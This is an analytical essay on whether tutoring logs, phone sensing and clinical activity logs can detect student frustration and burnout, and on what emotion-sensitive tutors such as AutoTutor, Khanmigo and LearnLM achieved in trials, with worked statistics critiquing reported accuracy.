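Workload is a separate problem because it can cause exhaustion but is not itself exhaustion. Logs can directly record some of a student's workload, such as the number of exercises completed and the hours between logging on and logging off, but the same workload may affect two students very differently. *Topic modeling and clustering in the trace data-driven analysis of job demands* used teachers' activity in Moodle to estimate their job demands. It leaves to further research whether those demands are associated with outcomes such as sickness absence.

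Loss of interest is harder to separate from burnout, since cynicism includes indifference to one's studies. The inventory measures indifference to those studies as a whole, whereas a tutor usually covers one subject. An algebra tutor could at best detect that a student no longer cares about algebra, and the same student may still care about history.

To distinguish burnout from depression, heavy workload or low interest, researchers would need to measure all four in the same students, and then test whether interaction logs improve the prediction of burnout once the other three are known. A detector that failed this test could still find students in difficulty, but its results would not justify calling that difficulty burnout.

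### Predicting one questionnaire from another

Many published models score much higher than any that use logs because they predict burnout from other questionnaires. Yeskuatov and colleagues describe one that used 303 university students' answers about social support and study habits and reached an F1 of 70%. Another, for 274 psychology students, reached 94.7%. That high score is unsurprising because the researchers used the survey answers to sort students into burnout and non-burnout profiles, then trained the model to predict those profiles from features of the same survey.

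Such models can help researchers understand which problems occur together. They can't show that a tutor could detect burnout without asking students anything, and a school willing to give students several questionnaires could simply include the burnout inventory.

### A detector that does worse than flagging everyone

Yeskuatov and colleagues therefore tried to detect burnout using only the records a university already holds. They recruited 688 computing students at a private university in Malaysia and excluded 123 first-semester students who had no academic record yet. For the remaining 565, they used 18 features, including average grade, credits earned, degree programme, gender and whether the student had a loan. They trained five algorithms to predict whether each student was high in exhaustion, high in cynicism or low in efficacy.

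Their best result was for exhaustion. Logistic regression reached an F1 of 68.4%, with a precision of 59.2%, a recall of 81.2% and an accuracy of 57.2%. Whether that is good depends on how many students were exhausted, which one can work out from the last three figures. The detector's errors are the exhausted students it missed and the other students it wrongly flagged. As a share of all students, these add up to 1 − accuracy, so:

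share exhausted = (1 − accuracy) / [(1 − recall) + recall × (1 / precision − 1)]

= 0.428 / (0.188 + 0.560) ≈ 0.57

If 57% of students were exhausted, labelling every student exhausted would give 57% accuracy, 57% precision and 100% recall. The F1 score would be 2 × 0.57 / 1.57, or about 73%, which is higher than the trained model's.

The paper's table of classes contradicts this. It lists 241 students as exhausted (42.65%) and 324 as not exhausted (57.35%). With those counts, a precision of 59.2% and a recall of 81.2% would give an accuracy of 68%, not 57.2%. The figures for two other algorithms conflict with the table in the same way, while those for cynicism and low efficacy fit it. The simplest explanation is that the table swaps the two exhaustion counts, although the paper's discussion repeats them. If the table is correct, some of the reported results must be wrong.

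The comparison below assumes that the counts are reversed. It uses the highest F1 and the highest accuracy from any algorithm, and the two sometimes come from different algorithms.

| Dimension | Best F1 | F1 from flagging everyone | Best accuracy | Accuracy from always guessing the commoner class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High exhaustion | 68.4% | 73% | 57.2% | 57.3% |
| High cynicism | 53.0% | 66% | 53.3% | 50.3% |
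| Low efficacy | 42.1% | 58% | 58.4% | 58.8% |

Flagging every student is useless in practice, and it does well on F1 only because F1 ignores students whom a detector correctly leaves unflagged. The exhaustion model flagged about 81% of the exhausted students and 75% of the others, so a flag is very weak evidence that a student is exhausted. The model's accuracy is also no better than always guessing the more common class, which makes up 57.35% of students whether or not the class table is correct.

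Yeskuatov and colleagues conclude that detecting signs of exhaustion and cynicism from university records is feasible, but neither their results nor their analysis of the features supports this. Only one of the 18 features, the level of the degree programme, had a statistically significant relationship with exhaustion, and 18 tests at the usual 5% threshold would produce about one such result by chance on average. Average grade had a weak relationship with cynicism. Students high in cynicism had a median of 3.38 out of 4, compared with 3.47 for the others.

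The study is a fair test of whether administrative records can reveal burnout, but it provides little evidence about tutor logs. Logs can change from week to week, whereas a student's loan or degree programme stays the same whether the student is thriving or exhausted. The researchers name the lack of behavioural data as a limitation and suggest adding attendance and each student's grade history.

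### What phones add

Phones record behaviour continuously, including much of what students do outside a course. In *Passive sensing data predicts stress in university students*, Shvetcov, Funke Kupper and colleagues (2024) collected location and movement data for 30 days from 409 Australian students using a mental health app. They compared these data with the students' answers to a stress questionnaire. Stress is related to burnout, but the questionnaire does not measure cynicism or efficacy.

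The correlations were weak. The strongest was 0.17, between stress and the number of places a student visited, which corresponds to about 3% of the variation in stress. More stressed students tended to visit more places, so here too more activity went with more strain. When the researchers tried to sort students into no stress, mild to moderate stress and severe stress, the AUC was below 0.5.

They then removed everyone with mild to moderate stress and tried to separate the two extremes. A neural network reached an AUC of 0.79, which rose to 0.90 when they also raised the threshold for severe stress. The paper reports that the higher threshold improved every model, but the AUC fell for three of the six. The best model's score could also be partly luck, because they tried six models on a small and shrinking sample.

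Even if the 0.90 is accurate, a university could not reproduce it, because the study left out moderately stressed students. These students are hard to classify, but a detector in daily use has to classify them, since a university could not exclude them without already knowing who they were. The participants were also unusual, because the study admitted only students who already had raised levels of psychological distress.

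### Physicians' logs

The closest tests of detailed activity logs against a burnout questionnaire come from hospitals and clinics. Physicians do much of their work in electronic health record software, which logs each action, such as opening a patient's file or writing a note. The best-known study, *Predicting physician burnout using clinical activity logs* (Lou, Liu and colleagues, 2022), followed 88 trainee physicians who completed a total of 416 monthly burnout surveys. The logs contained more than ten million actions, an average of 25,691 per physician per month. By comparison, the median PyTutor user sent about eight messages in total.

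Despite this volume of data, a model that used workload measures had an AUC of 0.595 for burnout, and one that used the timing of actions had an AUC of 0.581. The 95% range for the workload model was 0.355 to 0.808, so the logs could contain no information about burnout or a fair amount.

A later model, HiPAL, applied deep learning to logs from the same physicians. According to *A Narrative-Driven Computational Framework for Clinician Burnout Surveillance* (2025), it learned from the raw sequence of actions, such as logins and reviews of laboratory results, without features researchers had defined in advance. Yeskuatov and colleagues report an AUC of 0.648 for it. The gain is modest, and with only 88 physicians in the data, it is hard to be confident that it would hold for other physicians.

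The larger study by Tawfik and colleagues was more precise. Its AUC was 0.63, with a 95% range of 0.57 to 0.70, so physicians' logs probably contain some information about burnout, but not much. Under the equal-variance model, a detector with this AUC and a halfway threshold would flag 59% of burned-out physicians and 41% of the rest. If 28% of physicians were burned out, a flag would raise a physician's estimated chance of burnout only from 28% to 36%.

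Tutor logs could be either better or worse than physicians' record-system logs for detecting burnout. Physicians have to use the record system for most of the working day, so its logs cover much of the work that might cause burnout. A tutor covers only one part of a student's studies and is often optional. But students have more freedom to put work off, give up or work through the night, and their mood may affect those choices more than it affects a physician's clicks, which depend heavily on which patients arrive.

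Students also write to an LLM tutor in their own words, and someone who types "I don't see the point of this degree" provides evidence that click counts cannot. But there is little evidence on how well a model could use such remarks. Yeskuatov and colleagues describe a model for detecting burnout in Reddit posts that had an accuracy of 93% but an F1 of only 43%, which suggests that burnout was rare in the test data and that the model often missed it or raised false alarms. Finding posts about burnout is also easier than estimating how burned out a person is from their homework questions.

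The physician studies also measured burnout differently. Tawfik and colleagues used ten questions about exhaustion and feeling disconnected from other people at work, and none about efficacy. The physician results are therefore a reason to doubt claims of high accuracy for students, but they don't set an upper limit on how accurately tutor logs could reveal burnout.

### What an earlier burnout score adds

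When Lou and colleagues gave their model each physician's burnout score from the start of the study, its AUC rose from 0.595 to 0.829. But the earlier score alone did about as well, so the logs added nothing meaningful.

Burnout is a lasting condition, so a student who is burned out in October will probably still be burned out in November, and a model can predict this well by repeating the student's earlier survey answer. A company that combined tutor logs with a survey from the start of term could therefore report impressive accuracy even if the logs contributed nothing. A fair test would compare the combined model's accuracy with that of the survey alone.

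Logs would be more useful if they could identify students who had become burned out since the last survey, because a model that repeats old scores misses them. To test whether logs can do this, researchers would have to predict the change in each student's score, and the result from Lou and colleagues gives little reason to expect success.

### Why groups are easier than individuals

Logs may be better at finding groups with high burnout than at finding individuals with it. Yeskuatov and colleagues review a study of 233 primary care physicians from 60 clinics. For individual physicians, the main model had an AUC of 0.59, and the alternatives ranged from 0.56 to 0.66. But when the study's researchers combined the data by clinic, they could identify the quarter of clinics with the most burnout with 56% sensitivity and 85% specificity.

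If 15 of 60 clinics belonged to the worst quarter, a detector with these rates would find about eight of them and wrongly flag seven others. About 55% of the flags would be correct, compared with 25% for clinics chosen at random. Under the equal-variance model, a detector with an AUC of 0.59 and the same specificity would find only 24% of burned-out individuals. The clinic result is still imprecise because, with at most 15 clinics in the worst quarter, one clinic more or less changes the sensitivity by about seven percentage points.

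Groups are easier partly because personal differences average out. Suppose 20% of the variation in burnout comes from conditions that everyone in a clinic shares, such as understaffing, and 80% from personal circumstances such as sleep, family and temperament. Suppose also that the logs measure the shared conditions perfectly and the personal circumstances not at all. The correlation between the logs and burnout would then be:

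√[0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 / n)]

where n is the number of people whose scores are averaged. For one person it is 0.45. For a clinic of four, roughly the average in the study, it is 0.71, and for a group of 25 it is 0.93. The logs contain the same information throughout, but the personal circumstances they miss matter less and less to the group's average.

A high rate of burnout in a group does not show which members are burned out. If the rate is 40% instead of 20%, most members are still not burned out, and the logs in this example could not be used to distinguish them from those who are.

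The advantage of using group averages may also be smaller in schools. Physicians in a clinic share a workplace all day, while students in an algebra class may share a teacher for only a few hours a week. If shared conditions accounted for 2% of the variation in burnout instead of 20%, the correlation between the logs and average burnout in classes of 25 would fall from 0.93 to 0.58, even if the logs measured those conditions perfectly. Students on the same degree programme share more of their timetable and exams, so a programme may be a better unit than a class, but only if most of its students use the tutor.

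## Whether less frustration means a student is better off

Suppose a detector made no mistakes and showed that an exercise on fractions frustrated 30% of the students who tried it. The developer could cut this to 5% either by redrawing a misleading diagram or by swapping in an exercise that students could already do. Only the new diagram would be likely to help them learn fractions. Even an accurate measure of frustration therefore doesn't show whether students learn more, or feel better about their lives, when the score falls.

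### From confusion to frustration to boredom

Much of the research starts from a model that Sidney D'Mello and Arthur Graesser published in 2012. As *The Implications of a Subtle Difference in the Calculation of Affect Dynamics* (Karumbaiah, Andres and colleagues, 2018) describes it, a student who is absorbed in a task becomes confused when they reach an impasse, where they don't know enough to continue. They go back to concentrating if they resolve it, but feel stuck and become frustrated if they can't. If the frustration persists, they disengage and become bored. The model also allows for bored students becoming frustrated, though with less explanation.

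If the model is right, confusion is a normal part of learning something hard, and frustration is a sign that the confusion has gone on too long. A tutor should then give a confused student time to work things out, but help a frustrated one before boredom sets in.

*The Half-Life of Epistemic Emotions* (Zambrano, Ocumpaugh and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer model that gives motivation a larger role. Under this model, students who attempt something slightly beyond their skill, and believe they can manage it, should enjoy the struggle if they value the task and find the confusion intolerable if they don't. Even confident students should eventually run out of patience. If the model is right, a detector that flagged every struggling student would flag some who were enjoying themselves.

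Tests of the 2012 model have had mixed results. Karumbaiah and colleagues reviewed 14 studies and found that most of the support came from D'Mello and his collaborators. No other team had found that confusion led to frustration more often than expected by chance. Only one other team had found that frustration led to boredom, and that result was marginally significant.

The studies differed in the students' age and culture, the setting, and who labelled the emotions, any of which could help explain this. D'Mello's studies each had between 28 and 99 participants, mostly American undergraduates in a laboratory, who afterwards watched recordings of themselves and named what they had felt. In most of the other studies, observers coded students' emotions in classrooms, often in the Philippines.

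### The dispute over students who stay in the same state

The researchers also disagreed about how to count. Students often remain in the same state from one observation to the next. In most of their studies, D'Mello and his collaborators dropped these repeats before looking for transitions, while other researchers kept them. Both sides used a statistic called L:

L = [P(next | previous) − P(next)] / [1 − P(next)]

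Here P(next | previous) is how often one state follows another, and P(next) is how often that state comes next overall. L is 0 if the transition is as common as expected by chance, and positive if it is more common.

A hypothetical example shows how much the choice matters. Researchers have 100 pairs of consecutive observations of one student, who is concentrating in the second observation of 80 pairs. The student starts out confused in ten pairs, of which six end in confusion, three in concentration and one in frustration. For the transition from confusion to concentration, L is (0.3 − 0.8) / (1 − 0.8) = −2.5, far below chance.

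Suppose the researchers drop the repeats, which leaves 21 changes of state, ten of them into concentration. Confusion ends four times, and three of those times the student goes back to concentrating. L becomes (0.75 − 0.48) / (1 − 0.48), or about 0.52. The student hardly ever seemed to resolve confusion before, but now seems to do so much more often than chance.

Dropping repeats creates another problem, because once a state can't follow itself, the other states have to follow it more often. If a student moved at random among four equally common states, then with repeats removed, each state would follow any other a third of the time but make up only a quarter of next states overall. L would be (1/3 − 1/4) / (3/4), or about 0.11, so a test that treats zero as chance could show above-chance transitions in random data.

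Karumbaiah and colleagues tried both methods on 24,330 classroom observations of 180 students in the Philippines who were using Physics Playground, a game about forces and motion. With repeats included, students went from confusion to frustration, and from frustration to boredom, more often than expected by chance. But neither method substantially supported the model as a whole. The observers saw each student only about once a minute, so they would have missed any frustration that began and ended between two observations.

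A developer can reasonably use the model to describe how some students come to give up, but the evidence is too weak to justify programming a tutor to assume that a frustrated student will be bored next.

### How long each state lasts

Zambrano and colleagues measured duration by half-life, the time by which half of the episodes of a state have ended. They assumed that episodes end at a constant rate, so that:

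share still in the state after time t = 2^(−t / half-life)

Both sets of detectors from *Says Who?*, one trained on observers' labels and the other on students' self-reports, were run on 122 students' logs from Crystal Island. Boredom lasted longer than any other state with both, but its half-life was 319 seconds with the observer-trained detector and 93 seconds with the one trained on self-reports. After five minutes, about 52% of bored students would still be bored according to the first and 11% according to the second. A tutor that waited five minutes before stepping in would therefore seem either sensible or much too slow, depending on which labels were used to train the detector.

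Confusion faded fastest in this study, but D'Mello and Graesser found it to be one of the more persistent states when they had students and judges label recordings of AutoTutor sessions. In their data, frustration lasted a much shorter time than boredom.

Some of this apparent brevity may come from detector errors. If a student is frustrated for five minutes and a detector has an 80% chance of classifying each of the 15 clips correctly, the chance that it records one unbroken episode is 0.8¹⁵, or about 3.5%. It would usually record several short episodes instead. Zambrano and colleagues also left out each student's last episode. That is reasonable for a game played in class, but with a tutor that students can close at will, it would hide the frustration of those who quit, as in the PyTutor analysis.

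### Frustration, boredom and test scores

Studies that compare detected emotions with test results fairly consistently link boredom to worse results. Pardos and colleagues found that boredom was associated with lower test scores in old ASSISTments logs. *Says Who?* reports correlations from −0.12 to −0.39 between boredom and learning when observers supplied the labels.

Neither frustration detector in *Says Who?* showed such a link. But only 46 students were tested both before and after the game, so a correlation had to be stronger than about 0.29 in either direction to be statistically significant. The study could therefore have missed a moderate harm or benefit from frustration.

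A correlation near zero can also occur when the relationship isn't a straight line. According to Zambrano and colleagues, earlier research found that spending too little or too much time confused or frustrated is bad for learning. Suppose students who are frustrated for zero, four and eight minutes improve by 10, 14 and 10 points. If the three groups are the same size, the correlation between frustration and improvement is exactly zero, even though the students with four minutes improved most. A tutor that cut frustration by four minutes per student might then help those who had eight minutes and hold back those who had four.

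Long spells of frustration look bad for learning. Zambrano and colleagues cite work by Nasiar and colleagues in which extended boredom, confusion and frustration were all associated with low learning gains, while extended concentration and delight were associated with high ones.

It is less clear that the long spells caused the low gains. In another study that Zambrano and colleagues cite, Andres and colleagues found that students with sustained boredom scored lower on the tests both before and after the lesson. Students who knew less at the start may have been bored because they couldn't follow, and might have scored lower on the second test however they felt. The same could be true of prolonged frustration. If a student is frustrated because they never learned to find a common denominator, a tutor that cheers them up with jokes may remove the frustration without making them better at fractions.

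### The Cambridge experiment

An experiment can avoid this problem by randomly assigning students to different kinds of help. Megan Ennion, a doctoral student at the University of Cambridge, did this at a sixth-form college for students aged 16 to 18, and describes the design in *How can we … examine the impact of interactions with LLM chatbot tutors* (2025). Students worked on eight mathematics questions in two sets, which became gradually harder and were meant to be beyond what A-level students could be expected to do. They could attempt as many as they liked and use their assigned help however they chose.

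The results came out in 2026 in the *British Journal of Educational Technology*. According to News Anyway, 149 students each had help from a human tutor, from Khanmigo Lite (a simplified version of Khan Academy's AI tutor) or from a search engine with its AI features switched off. The human and AI tutors were both supposed to guide students without giving them the answers. After each 20-minute set of questions, students rated their effort and the task's difficulty from 1 to 5. Finally, each student picked some follow-up problems, with options from easy to very hard, and reported how stressed they felt, from "calm" to "very stressed".

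| | Human tutor | Khanmigo Lite | Web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students who felt stressed afterwards | 5.8% | 19.2% | 32% |
| Fall in rated difficulty between rounds | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0.15 |

By the end of the second round, students with the AI tutor reported pushing themselves significantly harder than those with a human tutor did. The human-tutored group attempted the most questions overall, but attempts in the AI group rose slightly more between rounds, by 0.4 of a question on average. The difficulty of the follow-up problems students chose depended on how much they already liked a challenge, not on the kind of help they received.

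The stress percentages come from small numbers of students. Lianhe Zaobao's *研究：AI辅导解数学难题与减压 效果不及真人教师*, a Chinese-language news report on the experiment, gives 154 valid questionnaires. The percentages fit 3 of 52 students with a human tutor, 10 of 52 with the AI tutor and 16 of 50 with web search, and these group sizes add up to 154. If those counts are right, a standard exact test shows that a gap as large as the one between the human and AI tutors would occur by chance about 7% of the time. A gap as large as the one between the AI tutor and web search would occur by chance even more often. Only the gap between the human tutor and web search is too large to be likely by chance.

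The experiment is therefore good evidence that a human tutor is less stressful than searching the web alone but weaker evidence about where an AI tutor falls between them.

### Persistence with strain

Students in the AI group felt they were straining, and about one in five was stressed by the end. The logs alone would not show this. They would look like growing engagement, because the students attempted more questions in the second round than in the first, even as the problems got harder. A high number of attempts is not a sign of strain either, since the human-tutored students attempted the most questions and were the least stressed.

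Students may keep going because the work is starting to make sense, or because something keeps prompting them to try again. An AI tutor that answers every message with another guiding question can keep students trying without helping them understand. News Anyway reports that the researchers call the AI a "relentless digital coach", which kept students working but did little to ease their sense of struggle. Ennion attributes this to chatbots being worse than teachers at noticing confusion and frustration. This is plausible, but the experiment did not test it. The human tutor may instead have explained the mathematics better, or students may have found a person's presence reassuring.

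Strain may sometimes be worthwhile. The AI group could have learned something lasting from their extra effort, but attempts and ratings can't show whether they did. A test a week later could have measured this. At least the stress did not put them off hard problems, since they were as willing as the others to choose them afterwards.

The researchers caution that the study was small and involved a single session at one college. Students had 40 minutes with a tutor, on problems they knew would be unusually hard, so the results may not apply to ordinary homework. Over a term, stress might fall as students got used to the chatbot, or rise as work accumulated. Ennion mentions funding for "a human teacher", so the comparison may be between one particular teacher and one particular product. The stress rating covers a single afternoon's feelings at most, so it is little guide to burnout or to how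 well a student's life is going.

### Why reducing frustration could help

The most practical reason to reduce frustration is that students who give up learn nothing more from the tutor. *One Click Away*, by Philip Oreopoulos and Nina Low, reports a two-year randomised trial of Khanmigo in 18 middle schools in Tennessee. Students used it in daily remedial mathematics sessions, where it coached them instead of giving answers. Assignment to the tutor raised achievement by about 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, and taking part actively for a full year raised it by an estimated 0.14. But the median student messaged the tutor on only a third of the days they practised, and in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Many messages were bare answers or clicks on suggested prompts.

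Active students seem to gain about twice as much, so if students stay away because a tutor that won't give answers frustrates them, reducing that frustration could help them considerably. But these figures don't show that frustration is the reason. Students may also find it quicker to guess again than to type a question, or may not want to talk about mathematics with a chatbot.

Anxious students have a stronger claim to early help, because a student who already expects to fail may take ten minutes of being stuck as proof that they will, while a confident classmate would just think the problem was hard. Adelaide University's *Could AI help students feel better about learning maths* (2026) presents research by Florence Gabriel and colleagues, who argue that AI systems could recognise signs of maths anxiety in what students type and adapt their replies before the feelings escalate. Such systems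 would need the right data and goals, and their benefits for anxious students would still need testing.

Reducing frustration can also benefit students without raising their test scores. Frustration is unpleasant, so if two versions of an exercise teach equally well, the less frustrating one is better for the student. This is the best justification for fixing unclear instructions, slow pages and answer boxes that reject "0.50" when the key has "0.5", none of which helps students learn.

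A tutor might also reduce frustration by choosing more suitable problems. The Hechinger Report's *The quest to build a better AI tutor* (2026) describes an experiment with close to 800 Taiwanese high school students learning Python. All of them had the same AI tutor, which was designed not to give away answers. Half got a fixed sequence of problems from easy to hard. For the other half, an algorithm chose each problem based on the student's answers, how often they revised their code and the quality of their conversations with the tutor. The second group did better on the final exam.

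The researchers wanted problems hard enough to avoid boredom and easy enough to avoid frustration, but the exam result does not show that students were less frustrated. Struggling students probably got easier problems than they would have in the fixed sequence, and strong students harder ones, so frustration might have fallen among the struggling students and risen among the strong ones. If the strong students learned more from the harder problems, a developer who judged the algorithm by average frustration could have rejected it even though it worked.

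### Why some frustration may be worth keeping

Students are often poor judges of what is helping them. *Note-taking is still king, but can AI help with context?* (Hofman, 2025) describes an experiment with more than 400 students at seven secondary schools in England. Each student read two short history passages, one with help from a language model and the other while taking notes, with or without the model. On a test three days later, students did better on the passages they had taken notes on. Yet many said the language model had been more helpful.

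Hofman suggests that the model's explanations made the material feel more accessible but removed "desirable difficulties", which are obstacles that make a task harder at the time but improve memory later. Picking out the main points of a passage and putting them into one's own words is one such obstacle. The students may have been partly right, however. Many asked the model about the historical background, and the test covered only the passages, so it could not measure anything else they learned.

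The experiment concerned effort and helpfulness and did not measure frustration, but it weakens the common argument that reducing frustration is good because students who find the work easier must be learning more. FutureEd describes a gap in the same direction in a 2026 preprint by Rismanchian and colleagues, who found that after ChatGPT's release students solved more word problems correctly when unsupervised but fewer in supervised exams.

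This doesn't mean that a tutor should set out to frustrate students. If the benefit comes from working through an obstacle, a student who has run out of ideas won't get it by being left alone. The argument supports waiting while a student is still trying new approaches, then giving the smallest hint that lets them continue. A tutor can't distinguish these situations from a frustration score alone, but it might be able to from the student's last few attempts. A student who gives the same wrong answer five times seems more likely to be stuck than one who gives five different wrong answers.

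Tutoring can also combine demanding questions with relief from frustration. In 2025 the education company Eedi and Google DeepMind ran an exploratory trial with 165 students in British secondary schools. LearnLM, a family of Google models built for teaching, drafted replies to students, and human tutors approved or edited every one. The tutors approved 82.3% of the drafts after changing at most two characters. Their most common reason for editing, given for 44.3% of edits, was to adjust the pace when the model's constant questions had frustrated a student.

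Students who got this combination did 10 percentage points better on a new problem than those who got only a standard hint. Students with a human tutor alone did 4.5 points better. The model's questions may have made students think harder, while the tutors stepped in when the questions became too much. The trial can't separate these two effects, because every student who received the model's questions also had a tutor deciding when to ease off.

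## What schools and tutors do with a score

In the Eedi trial, human tutors judged when a student had had enough questions. With a frustration score, software makes part of that judgement. How accurate the score has to be depends on how it is used, because a wrong guess hardly matters if it only makes a hint button brighter, but can matter a good deal if it sends a student to a counsellor.

### How accurate a flag has to be

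Suppose that responding to a flag does a frustrated student an amount of good b, and does a student who isn't frustrated an amount of harm h. If a share p of the flags is correct, responding does more good than harm on the whole when:

p > h / (h + b)

If responding to a correct flag does four times as much good as responding to a false one does harm, at least 20% of flags must be correct for the total good to match the total harm. If the good and the harm are equal, at least half must be correct.

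The same formula shows when a tutor doesn't need a detector. In the earlier MATHia example, about one flag in ten was correct at the halfway threshold. Among the 657 moments the detector left unflagged, students were frustrated in 16, or 2.4%. If a response is worth making even at a 2% chance of frustration, the tutor should make it for everyone. If it is worth making only above a 10% chance, these flags can't justify it. The stricter threshold raises that upper limit to 20%. A detector of this quality therefore helps only with responses that do a frustrated student roughly 4 to 40 times as much good as they do harm to a student who isn't frustrated.

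The table ranks five uses by how serious a mistake would be. The last column is a rough judgement, since the harms and benefits are hard to measure.

| Use | Cost of a mistake | Accuracy needed |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing an exercise that frustrates many students | A few hours of a designer's time | Most flags can be wrong if the errors are similar for the exercises compared |
| Changing a hint | A student gets more help than they needed | About one flag in ten correct |
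| Sending an encouraging message | Interruption or irritation | One in ten to one in five, if messages are rare and easy to ignore |
| Alerting a teacher | The teacher's attention, and possible embarrassment for the student | At least half correct, and few alerts |
| Referring a student for help | Worry, a record, and a counsellor's time | Too high for a score alone; a person has to check first |

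Alerts quickly become too frequent for a teacher to keep up with. Even with the stricter threshold, the detector would raise about 200 flags for a class of 25 in a 45-minute lesson, or more than four a minute, and about 160 would be false alarms. If the developers raised the threshold until half of the alerts were correct, the detector would catch only about one of the roughly 170 frustrated moments in the lesson.

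Calibration can help a great deal when a system starts out badly. Stanford SCALE's *Outcomes*, a list of research summaries on AI in education, includes a September 2026 study of 21 automated evaluators built on language models. Calibration raised the share of correct flags from 0.6% to 48.9%, but a teacher who acted on every flag would still be wrong about half the time.

Using a score to refer students to a counsellor is harder still. If burnout could be detected from tutor logs about as well as from physicians' logs, a detector would flag 59% of burned-out students and 41% of the rest. Suppose 28% of students are burned out, and a counsellor's short interview classifies 80% of each group correctly. Interviewing only flagged students would cut the number of interviews by just over half, and about 69% of those identified would really be burned out, compared with 61% if the counsellor interviewed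 everyone. But the counsellor would find only 47% of all burned-out students instead of 80%.

A university can offer some kinds of help to every student without using a detector. In a trial by Cachia and colleagues (2026), students who were told to use a mental health app reported more resilience and less loneliness. Burnout estimates for a whole degree programme are likely to be more accurate than those for individuals, and are better suited to decisions such as spreading out deadlines.

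### Encouraging frustrated cadets

DeFalco, Rowe and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting and Addressing Frustration in a Serious Game for Military Training*, tested what happens when a log-based detector triggers a message. They used the vMedic data from the 119 West Point cadets described earlier to build a frustration detector with an AUC of 0.692 and a kappa of 0.105. It relied mostly on game events, such as a rise in the casualty's heart rate or the player being out of cover.

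A message appeared when the detector's score passed 0.5. Because of oversampling, that score probably corresponded to about a 4% chance of frustration, which is how often observers had coded it. DeFalco and colleagues expected false alarms and chose messages that would do little harm if the detector was wrong.

An experiment in September 2015 compared five groups of cadets, 124 in total. One group received messages meant to raise their confidence, such as "Difficult doesn't mean impossible." The other groups received facts about the value of the training, appeals to their identity as soldiers, neutral facts about medical history, or no messages. The cadets played five scenarios, including two in which the casualty died whatever they did, and received at most one message in each.

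Cadets who got the confidence messages improved by 1.17 questions on a 20-question test, significantly more than those who got neutral facts (0.68) or no messages (0.43). Cadets who got the other two kinds of message improved by 0.61 and 0.35, which was not significantly more than either comparison group.

The detector found frustration almost as often with the confidence messages (6.3 times per cadet) as without them (6.7). The messages may have helped cadets persevere without making them feel better. But the count is a poor measure of relief, because nobody could win the scenario and a message could not stop the casualty's heart rate from rising.

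A second trial of the confidence messages, in March 2016, found no benefit. It had about 90 cadets in three groups. The log-based detector triggered the messages for one group, and a second group got them on a fixed schedule, at the average times from the earlier experiment. A posture detector was supposed to trigger them for the third group but never did, so that group became an unplanned control. The groups did not differ significantly in how much they learned or in how often observers saw frustration.

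The log-based detector sent a message to every cadet in its group, including the 38% whom observers never saw frustrated. Observers saw each cadet only in short glimpses, so they could have missed some frustration. Still, a detector triggered by every cadet can't identify which ones need encouragement.

DeFalco and colleagues suggest that the second trial may have failed because it was less frustrating, with three scenarios instead of five, or because cadets received fewer messages. They also acknowledge that it may simply be a failure to replicate. With about 30 cadets per group, the trial could reliably detect only a large difference, of about 0.7 standard deviations or more. The two experiments give some reason to try confidence messages in very frustrating tasks, but little reason to expect them to work in an ordinary lesson.

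### Who benefited from an emotional tutor

The best-known success is an emotion-sensitive version of AutoTutor. *A Time for Emoting* (D'Mello and colleagues, 2010) compared it with the ordinary version. The emotion-sensitive version monitored students' conversation, posture and faces for boredom, confusion and frustration. When it detected one, it offered sympathy or encouragement, and its messages blamed the material or the tutor, never the student. Both versions gave the same hints and explanations. The detector was right about half the time, compared with a quarter for guessing among its four options.

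The 84 participants had two half-hour sessions on computer literacy. Students with low prior knowledge learned more from the emotion-sensitive version of the tutor in the second session, but not in the first. Bosch and colleagues report this effect as about 0.7 standard deviations (d = 0.713). Students with low prior knowledge also did better on related topics the tutor had not covered. Students with more prior knowledge never benefited, and under some conditions the emotional support made their results worse.

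An effect of 0.7 is large for a tutor, but the estimate is imprecise. If the 84 students were evenly divided, the comparison had about 21 on each side, which gives a 95% range of roughly 0.1 to 1.3. It was one of four comparisons, across two sessions and two levels of prior knowledge, so chance could account for part of the effect.

The researchers think this is because support helps only once a student has run into difficulty, and irritates students who want to get on with the content. DeFalco and colleagues found a similar split among the cadets who received facts about the value of their training. The eight who scored low on a questionnaire about perseverance improved by 2.5 questions, while the 18 who scored high did slightly worse than before. The groups are small, so this only hints that a message can help one student and annoy another. An average across all students would hide both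 effects.

### Why a successful trial does not validate the detector

Besides having an emotion detector, the emotion-sensitive AutoTutor differed from the ordinary one by smiling and nodding at good answers and frowning at bad ones, whatever emotion it had detected. The trial tested these expressions together with the sympathetic words and the detector's timing, so any of them may be why students learned more. The result supports using the whole package with similar students, but it can't show that the detector recognised frustration.

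To test whether the detector matters, a school could send the same messages to two groups of students. Students in one group would get a message when the detector flagged them. Each student in the other group would get one when it flagged a randomly chosen classmate. Both groups would receive the same number of messages at the same times overall, so if the first group did better, the targeting would have to be the cause. The fixed schedule in the second cadet trial came close to this design, but the game frustrated most players at similar points, so the two groups got nearly the same messages at nearly the same times.

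Even if directing help to flagged students worked, that would not show that the detector had measured frustration. It might have flagged students who were stuck, and they can benefit from help whether or not they are frustrated. Researchers would still have to compare the flags with observations or self-reports of frustration.

A failed trial doesn't show that the detector is wrong, because the tutor's response to it may be ineffective. *From Reaction to Anticipation* describes a system by Padrón-Rivera and colleagues that gave hints when it detected confusion or frustration and congratulated students on correct answers. The system did not change how students felt. The detector could have missed the right moments, or the hints may not have helped students who were already upset.

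An intervention can also make students feel better without helping them learn more. DeFalco and colleagues describe a 2010 study by Arroyo and colleagues in which messages intended to stop students from gaming the system reduced gaming and frustration and increased interest, but did not improve learning.

### Emotional support from LLM tutors

LLM tutors can write their own responses to a student's mood instead of choosing from prepared messages. But recent trials have mostly given emotional support to everyone in a group, rather than in response to a detected emotion. Stanford SCALE's *Impact* list contained 166 randomised trials of AI in education in November 2026. None of the summaries of the newest 30 trials mentions a tutor that responds to detected emotions.

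Rief, Hladký and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational AI Meets Mindfulness*, tested a mathematics tutor with an animated fox called Matt at an international school in Japan. In one version, Matt offered breathing exercises, used a language model to chat with pupils about their feelings, and gave hints in gentler language. The other version only helped with the mathematics. The sample began with 252 seventh-graders, but because of illness and an incident on the subway, only 42 completed the whole study.

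The two groups did not differ significantly in learning or in anxiety about mathematics. Pupils with the gentler version agreed more strongly that Matt supported them and cared about their well-being, though the overall scores for support and warmth did not differ significantly. These pupils also completed 42% fewer steps, and their test scores rose by 0.33 points, compared with 0.95 in the other group. A study of 42 pupils can't rule out that this difference was real, so Rief and colleagues are too optimistic in concluding that the time spent on breathing and conversation did not hinder learning.

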